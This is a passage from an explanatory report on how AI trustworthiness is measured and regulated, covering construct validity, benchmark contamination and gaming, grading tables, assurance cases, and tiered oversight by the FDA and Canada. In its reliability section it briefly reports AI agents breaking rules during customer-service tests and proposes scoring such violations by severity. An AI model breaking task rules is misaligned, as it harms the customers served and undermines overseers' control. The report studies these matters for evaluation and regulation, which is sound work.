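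A well-known example of a misleading proxy comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offered extra care to people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' future health costs. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with patients' medical records. At the same score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

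The mistake was using cost as a measure of need. Checking the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would not have revealed this, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

Psychologists call the missing quality construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what people say it measures. They developed the idea for tests of things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can directly observe an AI system's fairness, robustness or reasoning either.

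Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at construct validity in tests of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, from leading research conferences. They found that:

- 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for "harmlessness" were a typical case.
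- 53% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators intended.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. Even so, a regulator should not assume that a benchmark called "safety" is closely related to the harms the regulator is worried about.

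Validity also depends on the claim a score is used to support. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less clearly valid as evidence of logical reasoning in general. The score would be even weaker evidence that a model could interpret the benefits agency's eligibility rules.

### What averages hide

Even a valid measure can mislead when a report gives only the average. Two AI agents (systems that take actions such as issuing refunds) could both succeed 90% of the time. One might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of success on every task. Staff could learn to keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but they would have to check everything the second one did.

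In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics to capture such differences. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, find the agent's success rate p on it, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task that an agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0. The first imaginary agent would score 1 and the second 0.64.

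Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. However, newer models were better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules. The researchers note that they tried only one set-up of tools for each benchmark, so the same models might behave differently in other products.

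The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the answer key. Removing those tasks made the agents look much better at judging their own chances of success, since some had seemed overconfident only because the key was wrong.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes the gap between average and consistent performance easier to see, because its questions are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single attempt, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. But the same five passed an average of only 86% of the groups when passing required answering all four variants correctly on each of four attempts.

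If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would pass only about 61% of the groups, because each requires 16 correct answers. So the errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. An organisation that knew this could, for example, have staff check any answer that depends on an image, but it could not learn about the pattern from an average of 97%. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

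Averages are especially risky for rare, serious harm. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. They score safety separately by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. An agent with serious violations in 1% of tasks and an agent with minor violations in 4% would both score 0.99. Someone choosing between them would need the counts at each level of severity, which Rabanser and colleagues also publish.

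### Principles with few metrics

A small set of metrics also tends to cover the principles that are easiest to measure, above all fairness, which had the most developed metrics in McCormack and Bendechache's survey. For some other principles, the survey lists only topics that might become metrics.

The survey may exaggerate the gap. Its search terms included "bias", "fairness", "explainability" and "transparency", but not "privacy", "robustness" or "security", so it was likely to miss technical work on those subjects. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, propose three metrics for robustness. The gap is more likely to be real for accountability and societal well-being, where it is hard to say what a formula would count.

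The benefits agency's monthly report could contain six fairness figures and nothing on whether claimants understand how to appeal. Managers who see six good figures may conclude that the system is trustworthy, even though the report covers only one principle. The agency could reduce this risk by listing every principle it considers relevant and writing "not measured" where it has no evidence.

### Metrics as targets

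People who are rewarded for a good score have a reason to improve it by any means available. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed a version of it in monetary policy in the 1970s.

Benchmark scores can become inflated without any dishonesty. Bean and colleagues describe how researchers who compete on a popular benchmark gradually settle on techniques that suit that benchmark. The questions can also end up in a model's training data. Models have scored significantly lower on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, so part of the rise in scores probably reflects familiarity with the test. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites inflated test results as one reason why evaluations often fail to predict how AI will perform in real use.

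Organisations can also game metrics about their own work. If the benefits agency had to reduce its rate of wrongful flags, reviewers could start recording borderline claims as irregular, which would lower the rate but leave claimants worse off. Completeness is even easier to manipulate. In the census data, a question mark stands for a missing answer, and ETSI found 4,262 gaps by looking for these marks. A program that counted every non-empty cell as complete would have reported 100% completeness.

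One form of gaming is to make up for a weakness in one area with easy gains in another. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, designed an assessment that rules this out. They tested an AI system that answers questions about renting a home in New South Wales, Australia. Each response had to meet up to three requirements:

- **Legal correctness:** it applies the right rules to the renter's situation.
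- **Evidence integrity:** the sources exist, are relevant and support what the system says.
- **Decision safety:** the system answers only when it should, and otherwise asks for more information, declines or refers the renter to someone else.

There were also seven kinds of "hard failure", such as inventing a source or stating a deadline without support. A response counted as trustworthy only if it met every requirement that applied and had no hard failure. The researchers score each requirement as 1 or 0 and multiply the scores, so a single 0 makes the result 0. Under this rule, the imaginary firm in the previous section could not have offset its assistant's weak resistance to manipulation with good data protection.

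Liang and colleagues compared five versions of the system, which all used the same small language model but had progressively more safeguards. Two legal experts judged the responses to 300 test questions. The table gives the results for four of the versions.

| Version | Accurate answers | Trustworthy responses | Hard failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No added safeguards | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% |
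| Selects evidence before answering | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% |
| Also checks statements against the evidence | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% |
| All safeguards | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% |

The safeguards cut hard failures by nearly three-quarters but left accuracy almost unchanged, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement. The two middle versions had identical accuracy but differed in how many trustworthy responses they gave. That difference was only 18 questions, however, and the researchers report statistical tests only for the first and last versions.

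The method prevents a high score on one requirement from compensating for a low score on another, but a developer could still game each requirement separately. The safeguards also targeted the same faults that the assessment counted, so some improvement was to be expected. The researchers guarded against overfitting by fixing the system's design before they looked at the test questions. That was sensible for a single study, but it can't show how reliable the measures would be after companies had competed on them for several years.

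### Would better metrics solve the problem?

Assessors could catch some of these failures with better metrics, and more of them. They can detect a model that flags nothing by calculating its precision and detection rate, which costs little once staff have reviewed a sample of the claims that the model did not flag. They can detect inconsistency by repeating tests. This costs more, since running every task five times means paying for five times as many runs, but the method is straightforward.

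More metrics can also help with poor proxies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two checks from measurement theory. Different measures of the same quality should broadly agree, and they should be distinguishable from measures of other qualities. If four tests of mathematical reasoning rank models in four unrelated ways, at least some of them measure something else. Agreement is weaker evidence, because measures can share a flaw. Hospital bills, insurance payments and numbers of appointments would all understate the needs of patients who struggle to get care. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had separate data on how ill the patients were.

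Gaming is harder to prevent, because people will have a reason to try it for as long as the results have consequences. Assessors can make it more difficult by using new questions each year, keeping some of them secret, and having someone other than the provider do the measuring. Researchers will probably fill some of the gaps in coverage by developing more metrics for privacy and robustness. But to find out whether claimants can use the appeals process, the agency would do better to watch some of them try to appeal than to rely on a metric.

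More metrics also create problems. If an agency tracks twenty independent metrics, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, it will get at least one false alarm in about 64% of months. A provider with twenty results can publish only the most flattering ones, unless the regulator has specified in advance which ones to report.

The conflict between fairness measures would remain even if every metric were perfect, because it follows from arithmetic. More metrics would make it easier to see, but someone would still have to decide which kind of unfairness matters more for a given system.

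## How is a principle broken down into indicators and evidence?

If the benefits agency cannot tell from metrics alone whether its model is fair, it has to decide which metrics to use, what other evidence to collect, and how all of it bears on fairness. Researchers and standards bodies have published methods for this. In one, assessors grade a system against a table. In another, they start from the harm the system could do. In a third, the people responsible for the system write an argument that others can challenge.

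### Grading a system against a table

The AI Ethics Impact Group introduced the VCIO model, short for values, criteria, indicators and observables, in *From Principles to Practice*, a report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020). A value is a principle such as transparency, and a criterion defines when a system fulfils it. People usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they look for indicators, which are signs that it does. Observables are the graded answers for each indicator. One transparency indicator is who has access to information about the data and the model. Its observables range from everyone, to all people directly affected, to only intermediaries such as regulators and courts, to nobody.

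VDE, a German engineering association, later turned the model into a detailed specification. For *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) worked with experts from companies such as Siemens and SAP to write tables for five values. Grades run from A (fully met) to G (not met at all).

An assessor grading the agency's model for fairness would use three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. The first has seven indicators, one of which is whether the developers have metrics for tracking fairness. A single metric earns an E and several earn a D. For a C, the metrics must also match the developers' stated definition of fairness and cover the system's whole life. For a B, the developers must also have worked out the metrics with the people affected, including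 marginalised groups. For an A, they must publish the metrics as well.

Each step up would be an improvement, but the agency could climb from D to A without narrowing the gap between the two groups in needless reviews, because the grade depends on whether the metrics exist, not on their results. The only numerical thresholds in the three fairness criteria are for the share of renewable energy that data centres use.

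A VCIO grade is therefore mostly evidence of how carefully the developers worked, which is useful to buyers comparing products. A regulator would have to add limits on results, and probably a minimum grade, since Hauschke and Hildebrandt deliberately set no minimum and leave the product's risk out of the grading.

Putting results into the observables also creates problems. In the 2020 report's draft table for justice, the best answer on whether developers have analysed the training data for bias is that they have ensured demographic parity, equal odds and equal opportunity. For the agency, demographic parity would mean flagging the same share of claims in each group, and equal odds would mean having the same detection rate and false positive rate in each. Suppose the model detected 80% of irregular claims and wrongly flagged 1.6% of legitimate ones in both groups. Because irregular claims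 are twice as common in Group B, the model would flag about 4.8% of all claims there and 3.2% in Group A. Only a model that flagged legitimate claims as often as irregular ones could meet every condition, and it would be useless for telling them apart. The report describes its tables as work in progress, and the VDE specification mentions these metrics only as examples.

The AI Ethics Impact Group accepts that people have to negotiate at every level, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's report uses the example of a lake to show why. Residents who drink from the lake want a low phosphate level, while people who fish there prefer a higher one because it feeds the fish. Both groups care about water quality and accept phosphate as an indicator, but they disagree about whether the level should be high or low.

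### Starting from possible harm

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), published by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, sets out a method that begins with the damage a system could do. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. After describing the system and its boundaries, the assessor rates the "protection requirement" of each dimension as low, medium or high, and can skip any dimension rated low. Reliability can't be rated low, because if a system's wrong outputs did no damage, a program that produced random answers could replace it.

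Fairness would have a high rating for the benefits agency, because needless reviews can seriously harm families. The assessor then analyses the risks, which for fairness fall into two areas: unfair behaviour that a model learns during development, and unfairness that arises later as conditions change. For each relevant risk, the assessor writes an objective stating when the remaining risk would be acceptable, and then criteria for judging whether the system meets it. The agency might decide that the false positive rate in Group B should be at most 1.25 times the rate in Group A. The ratio is now 2.04, so the model would fail this criterion.

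From here the assessor works back up, recording the measures that reduce the risk. These can apply to four parts of the system:

- **Data:** the agency could re-examine old decisions for signs that reviewers scrutinised Group B more closely.
- **AI component:** it could find better information for predicting which of Group B's claims are irregular.
- **Embedding** (the software around the model): it could hide details that reveal a claimant's group from the reviewers' screens.
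- **Operation:** it could recalculate the ratio every month.

The assessor then judges in writing whether the measures are enough, first for each risk area, then for each dimension and finally for the whole system. The final judgement has to cover trade-offs between dimensions. The agency would face at least one such trade-off, because calculating error rates by group requires recording each claimant's group, which makes data protection harder.

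Poretschkin and colleagues suggest metrics but set no thresholds, for the same reason that defenders of broad frameworks give. They do give an example of thresholds that vary by use. The BLEU score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a machine translation matches a human one. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A field can set such thresholds once it has settled on a metric, which has not happened for fairness.

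The agency would therefore still choose its own limit. The main benefit is that it must also justify the limit for this particular use in a document that outsiders can check. An official who thinks 1.25 is too generous can then dispute the stated justification. Poretschkin and colleagues add that independent assessors can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's, which gives more assurance.

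The rule for skipping dimensions is riskier. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) lists several weaknesses of risk-based methods. Assessors may overlook hazards because their judgements are subjective, and they often leave out the people a system affects. Small risks can also add up when organisations combine systems, as happened when banks pooled subprime mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. An assessor who skips a dimension at the start will probably never collect the evidence that would show this was a mistake.

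### Writing an argument that others can attack

Burr and colleagues, whose method comes from the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, propose using assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Assurance cases have traditionally dealt with safety, but Burr and colleagues extend them to goals such as fairness. They illustrate the method with software for analysing heart scans and a system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure.

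The agency's main claim might be that its model, as caseworkers use it, does not place an unjustified burden on legitimate claimants in Group B. It can't argue that the two groups have equal error rates. It could argue instead that needless reviews do little harm and that the difference has an innocent explanation. An invented version of the case might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Possible challenge |
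|---|---|---|
| Needless reviews rarely delay a payment | Payment dates for the 192 legitimate claims that the model flagged | The average delay may be short even if a few families wait for weeks |
| Reviewers are not harsher on Group B | Second reviewers re-check a sample without knowing the claimant's group | The second reviewers may have learned the same habits |
| Claimants can contest a review | A written procedure and a low number of complaints | Claimants may not know that the procedure exists |
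| Together, these points justify the burden | The agency's written reasoning | Some claimants may experience any review as an accusation, and nobody asked them |

The last challenge concerns the reasoning, so it would stand even if all the evidence were sound. A table of grades has no obvious place for such an objection. The other challenges show what evidence to collect next. The agency could report the longest delays as well as the average, and ask a sample of claimants whether they know how to complain.

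The obvious danger is that the agency seeking approval writes the argument. In this example, the agency has moved the discussion from unequal error rates, where its evidence is poor, to delays, where it may be better. Sometimes that is legitimate, because delays may be what hurts claimants. But a regulator who checks only the claims in the document could miss the ones the agency chose not to make, so it would be safer for the regulator to specify some claims in advance. Assurance cases are also hard to compare, since two agencies with the same model could submit quite different arguments.

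### Ninety-five methods and what they leave out

All three methods require a way to collect the evidence. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a certification scheme that supplies technical tests for this purpose. Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed the scheme with CertX, a Swiss certification company, after analysing 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. It has 139 objectives and 260 "means of compliance", which are processes, documents or technical methods that an applicant can use to meet the objectives.

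The researchers identified 95 technical methods and more than 55 metrics for assessing properties such as robustness and explainability. They chose 50 methods and 35 metrics for practical testing based on their relevance, running time and computing needs. They then tried the scheme's tools on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. Much of the testing is automatic, so a change to the model or its data can trigger new tests.

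This goes further than a questionnaire, but coverage is uneven:

| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |

Human oversight has the most objectives, but Forster and colleagues report that it lacks established technical methods and metrics. Fairness and data privacy are not in the table because the team left them for later versions. The team also points out that fairness has many metrics, but none is universally accepted.

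The scheme would therefore be of limited help to the benefits agency, whose main problems are fairness and how caseworkers use the model. It would also need new methods for large language models, which Forster and colleagues consider difficult to assess because their outputs depend on context and are sometimes unpredictable. Both systems in the trials recognise images, so the trials provide little evidence of how well the scheme would work for chatbots or agents.

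### What a usable indicator must specify

In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, De Santis and Esposito match requirements in the EU's AI Act to example metrics. Those for human oversight include "human-in-the-loop rate" and "intervention latency", which is how long a person takes to step in. These names are a good start, but two organisations could easily use the same name for different measurements. A human-in-the-loop rate of 100% might mean that a person saw every output, could have overruled every output, or seriously considered every output.

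An indicator is usable only when someone else could calculate it from the same records and know what the result is for. For the agency's needless reviews, a full specification might look like this:

| Item | The agency's indicator (invented) |
|---|---|
| Unit | A ratio of two percentages |
| Numerator | Share of legitimate claims in Group B that the model flags |
| Denominator | The same share in Group A |
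| Data source | Reviewers' verdicts, with a second reviewer re-checking one in ten |
| Cycle | Calculated monthly, judged on the last three months |
| Owner | The head of quality, who does not manage the team that runs the model |
| Reference value | 1.25 at most |
| Current value | 2.04 |
| Qualitative judgement | A panel that includes claimants reads thirty needless reviews from each group and describes the harm |

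Reviewers' mistakes can change the false positive rate much more than errors in the agency's estimate of how many irregular claims the model missed. If the model had missed 32 irregular claims in Group B instead of 16, the rate there would be 3.4% instead of 3.3%. If half of the 64 flagged claims in Group B that reviewers recorded as irregular were in fact legitimate, the rate would be 4.9%. The agency should therefore pay for second reviews of flagged claims before it pays for a larger sample of unflagged ones.

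The length of the cycle matters because the counts are small. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 2.7 using one month's figures. Three months at the same rates would narrow it to between 1.7 and 2.4. Both intervals are well above the limit, but a ratio of 1.4 in a single month would be much harder to interpret.

The agency also needs to justify its reference value. It could compare the model with equal treatment, with a legal limit, or with the procedure the model replaced. If human caseworkers used to produce a ratio of 3, the model is an improvement but still falls short. The panel's reading then helps officials decide how much the shortfall matters. It may also show that the indicator has poor construct validity, for instance because the worst harm comes from wrong verdicts in reviews, which the ratio does not count.

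### Should anyone add the indicators up?

A label or a pass mark requires combining indicators, and the two versions of VCIO do this in opposite ways. In the 2022 specification, the assessor converts the grades A to G into 0 to 6 points and rounds their average. For example, under the criterion for fairness during development, the developers of an imaginary System X might have done everything well except that they never analysed their data for bias, while those of an imaginary System Y did everything fairly well.

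| | System X | System Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Analysis of the data for bias | G | B |
| Each of the other six indicators | A | B |
| Average points | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Grade from the rounded average | B | B |
| Grade if the lowest indicator decides | G | B |

Both systems average a B, with System X slightly ahead before rounding. Changing the weights would not help much, because System X would average a G only if the analysis for bias had more than nine-tenths of the total weight.

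The specification then averages the three criteria to get the grade for fairness. If System X has an A for both working conditions and ecological sustainability, its average is 0.33, which rounds to an A. A developer who did nothing about fairness during development but was excellent on the other two criteria would still get a C for fairness overall.

Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2020 report recommends minimum requirements instead. The AI Ethics Impact Group considers its indicators necessary conditions, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. A school may allow this between tests, but a lake with too much phosphate has poor water however good its salt level is. Similarly, checking an AI system for bias and then ignoring the results is no better than never checking.

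Hauschke and Hildebrandt partly agree. They allow for "negative anchor" indicators, where a G on the indicator automatically gives the whole criterion a G. They did not make the analysis for bias a negative anchor, though that would have fixed the problem with System X.

Minimums have drawbacks too. The 2020 report acknowledges that a provider has little reason to improve one indicator if the overall grade stays the same, and suggests adding a plus sign to the grades of systems that exceed the minimum. A strict minimum also hides differences among failures. System X would receive the same G as a system that failed all seven indicators, and one mistaken measurement could give a good system a low grade.

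The alternative is a profile, which reports each result without combining them. The 2020 label is only partly a profile, because it shows six ratings without a total but each rating combines several results. A full profile under the 2022 specification would have twelve letters for fairness alone, which a regulator's staff could read but most shoppers would not.

These approaches can be combined. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes first excluding any use that fails minimum conditions for people's rights, and then comparing the remaining options on several criteria. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial, but the order makes sense. The agency could reject any model whose decisions claimants cannot contest, and then compare the others on detection, error rates and delays. It would have to decide which conditions belong in the first stage, and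 most of the disagreement would probably be about that choice.

### The case for tiers that people can rank

Buyers have a good reason to want something simpler than a profile. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a July 2026 paper from the Digital Trust Council, uses economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons" to make the economic case for independent certification in tiers. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims, so a company that spends money on quality can't charge more for it.

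The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information may not solve the problem, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives material to competitors and to people who might sue, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids that risk.

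The paper proposes LEED, a rating system for green buildings, as a model. A building earns credit in categories such as energy, water and materials, and can reach one of four levels without a perfect score in any of them. An AI system with strong results for safety and transparency, but no long-term evidence of benefit, could similarly qualify for an entry tier. Its provider would then know what evidence it needed for the next tier. The paper also compares ten existing instruments and gives only one, the Swiss consumer label Digital Trust Label, its top rating for sending a clear signal to the market.

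A town council choosing between five suppliers will not read five assurance cases, and without a reliable ranking it may choose the cheapest. Tiers could also reward providers for exceeding a legal minimum, which a pass-or-fail test can't do.

However, LEED can let strengths offset weaknesses partly because building codes separately set minimum requirements for fire safety and other hazards. AI tiers would need similar minimums, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* includes them in its design. Rankings also make most sense among systems with the same use, since a top-tier film recommender can't replace a middle-tier benefits model. The paper offers no data on whether higher-tier AI systems would do less harm. Without such data, a tier is better evidence for choosing between acceptable products than for deciding whether a product is acceptable.

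### Can indicators produce trust?

*Beyond Abstract Compliance*, the January 2026 paper that separates trust from compliance with standards, raises a deeper objection to all of these methods. It describes trust as a moral relationship in which one party accepts being vulnerable to another, who then owes honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect. People can have that relationship with an agency or its staff, but not with a ratio of error rates. Certifying the system as trustworthy may even draw attention away from the people responsible for it.

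*Beyond Abstract Compliance* draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. It proposes principles such as respect for others and the good of the community, to be put into practice through long-term collaboration with the people a system affects. People who have experienced discrimination or surveillance may distrust a new system even if it meets every formal requirement, and the paper treats this distrust as legitimate, not as a failure to correct.

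If the agency once accused hundreds of Group B claimants of fraud without good reason, an A rating on a label would not oblige them to trust the agency now. The objection is sound against any promise that certification will produce trust.

A regulator, however, must decide whether the agency may use the model. If officials refused to consider indicators, they would still have to make that decision, but with less knowledge of how the model affects claimants. The paper itself accepts that replacing all the existing tools is not feasible and recommends adapting them.

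The objection is more useful as advice about who should choose the indicators and judge the evidence. The 2022 VCIO specification already reserves its best grades for developers who define fairness together with marginalised groups, but an agency could meet that requirement by holding one meeting and ignoring what people said. A regulator could also ask for a record of what claimants proposed, what the agency changed as a result, and why it rejected the rest. Even a good record would not prove that the relationship was respectful, though an empty one would be fairly strong evidence that it was not.

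## How do regulators match the evidence they ask for to the decision at stake?

Several regulators use tiered assessment, which requires more extensive and rigorous evidence when more is at stake, because organisations can't afford to collect every kind of evidence for every system. The benefits agency would waste money writing a full assurance case for a model that sorts incoming letters by department, but an assurance case might be the least claimants should expect for a model that stopped their payments.

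Each scheme follows similar steps. Someone identifies the decision that the AI system will affect, judges how much harm a wrong decision could do, and assigns the system to a tier, which determines the evidence required. Setting the tier first makes it harder for an organisation to collect whatever evidence is convenient and then argue that it is enough.

Regulators of US medicines, Canadian government services, European aviation and US banks all match the evidence they ask for to the decision at stake in some form. They disagree about what should determine a system's tier, and this affects which systems escape close scrutiny.

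### Drug submissions: influence and consequence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and companies increasingly use AI to produce some of the evidence they submit. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. A former FDA official cited in Eglovitch (2025), *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, said the total had passed 800 by December 2025.

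The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance on how companies can show that such a model is credible. It covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering that question.
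3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's outputs are credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The tier comes from the third step, which assesses model risk. Model risk combines the model's influence, which is how much its output counts relative to other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision. The company rates the two separately. It should rate the consequence only by how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be, ignoring how it plans to use the model. The FDA took these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

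One of the FDA's two hypothetical examples concerns Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from their characteristics and laboratory results, so that those at low risk can go home. The model alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

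In the other example, the manufacturer of Drug B, an injectable, wants to use a model to check from images whether each vial contains the right volume.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample of vials from each batch |
| Model's influence | High | Low |
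| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

Drug B's model has a lower risk only because staff also measure a sample. A company can therefore lower the tier by relying less on the model, without improving it. This is sensible if the other evidence would catch the model's mistakes, but a sample catches common mistakes much better than rare ones. If staff measure 20 vials from a large batch, they will almost certainly find underfilled vials when half the batch is underfilled, but there is an 82% chance they will find none when 1% is. The FDA leaves experts to judge how strong the other evidence must be before the model's influence counts as low.

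The tier then affects what the company has to show. The FDA may request only minimal information for some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may request details of the model's design, data, training and evaluation, and sometimes more. The test data should be independent of the development data, for instance by coming from a different clinical trial. Every performance figure should have a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should evaluate the two together. The criteria for acceptable performance should be stricter for high-risk models, though the FDA gives no numbers.

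The FDA's examples stop after the third step, because the right evidence depends on details of the drug. But a high rating would be demanding for Drug A. If the company applied its model to data from an earlier trial, and none of the 100 participants it classed as low risk had the reaction, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the reaction rate in that group would still be about 3%. With 300 such participants and no reactions, it would be about 1%. Either figure may be too high for a reaction that can kill, and early drug trials often have fewer than 300 participants.

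If the evidence falls short, the FDA lists five possible outcomes. For Drug A, they might look like this:

- The company reduces the model's influence, for example by having a doctor examine everyone whom the model classes as low risk.
- It tests the model more rigorously or adds development data.
- It introduces controls, such as a wearable monitor and a hotel room near the hospital.
- It tries a different kind of model.
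- It drops the proposed use or narrows it.

This is more useful than a bare pass or fail because the company can change the decision procedure as well as the model. The FDA also encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before they run the tests. A company that wrongly rated Drug A's model as low risk could then learn of the mistake before spending a year gathering the wrong evidence.

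However, the guidance was still a draft in September 2026, although the comment period had closed on 7 April 2025 (Baser, 2026, *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*). Even a final version would consist of recommendations, and companies could use another approach that satisfied the law. The main US drug industry association had asked the FDA to clarify how human involvement affects the risk rating and how to treat a system made up of several models. The answers could change a system's tier.

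Staff changes may slow the answers. The FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have all left, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The agency's drug centre is still planning related work, and added guidance on software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations to its July 2026 agenda (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

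### Canada: a score from a questionnaire

Canada's federal government relies less on case-by-case judgement. Before a department deploys an automated decision system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score and an impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this requirement covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The requirement would probably cover a welfare agency's model for flagging claims.

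The current version, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum score for each area of risk:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
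| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | |

The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate impact) up to 50%, Level III (high impact) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high impact) anything higher.

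Suppose the benefits agency were Canadian and its model scored 90 out of 169 (53%) for risk, making it a Level III system. If the agency earned 62 mitigation points, just over 80% of the maximum, the model's risk score would fall to 76.5 (45%), making it Level II. With 61 points, the model would stay at Level III.

One mitigation point could therefore change what the agency has to do. At every level, it must consult lawyers, test and monitor the system's results, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Peer review begins at Level II, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance requires at least one expert at Levels II and III. Canada's directive has traditionally allowed systems at Levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement, but required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

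A more basic weakness is that the scoring adds together points from different areas. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact, but zero in every other area, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which would place it in Level II. A real system is unlikely to score zero everywhere else, but severe effects on people still cannot put a system in Level III unless other answers add enough points. The FDA's approach would instead rate the consequence as high from the start.

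The rule for missing information also makes the assessment less cautious about risk. A department that does not know the answer to a question is instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for questions about risk it means that ignorance lowers the score. If the benefits agency did not know the answers behind six of its 90 points, it would score 84, just under 50%, and its model would be Level II without any mitigation.

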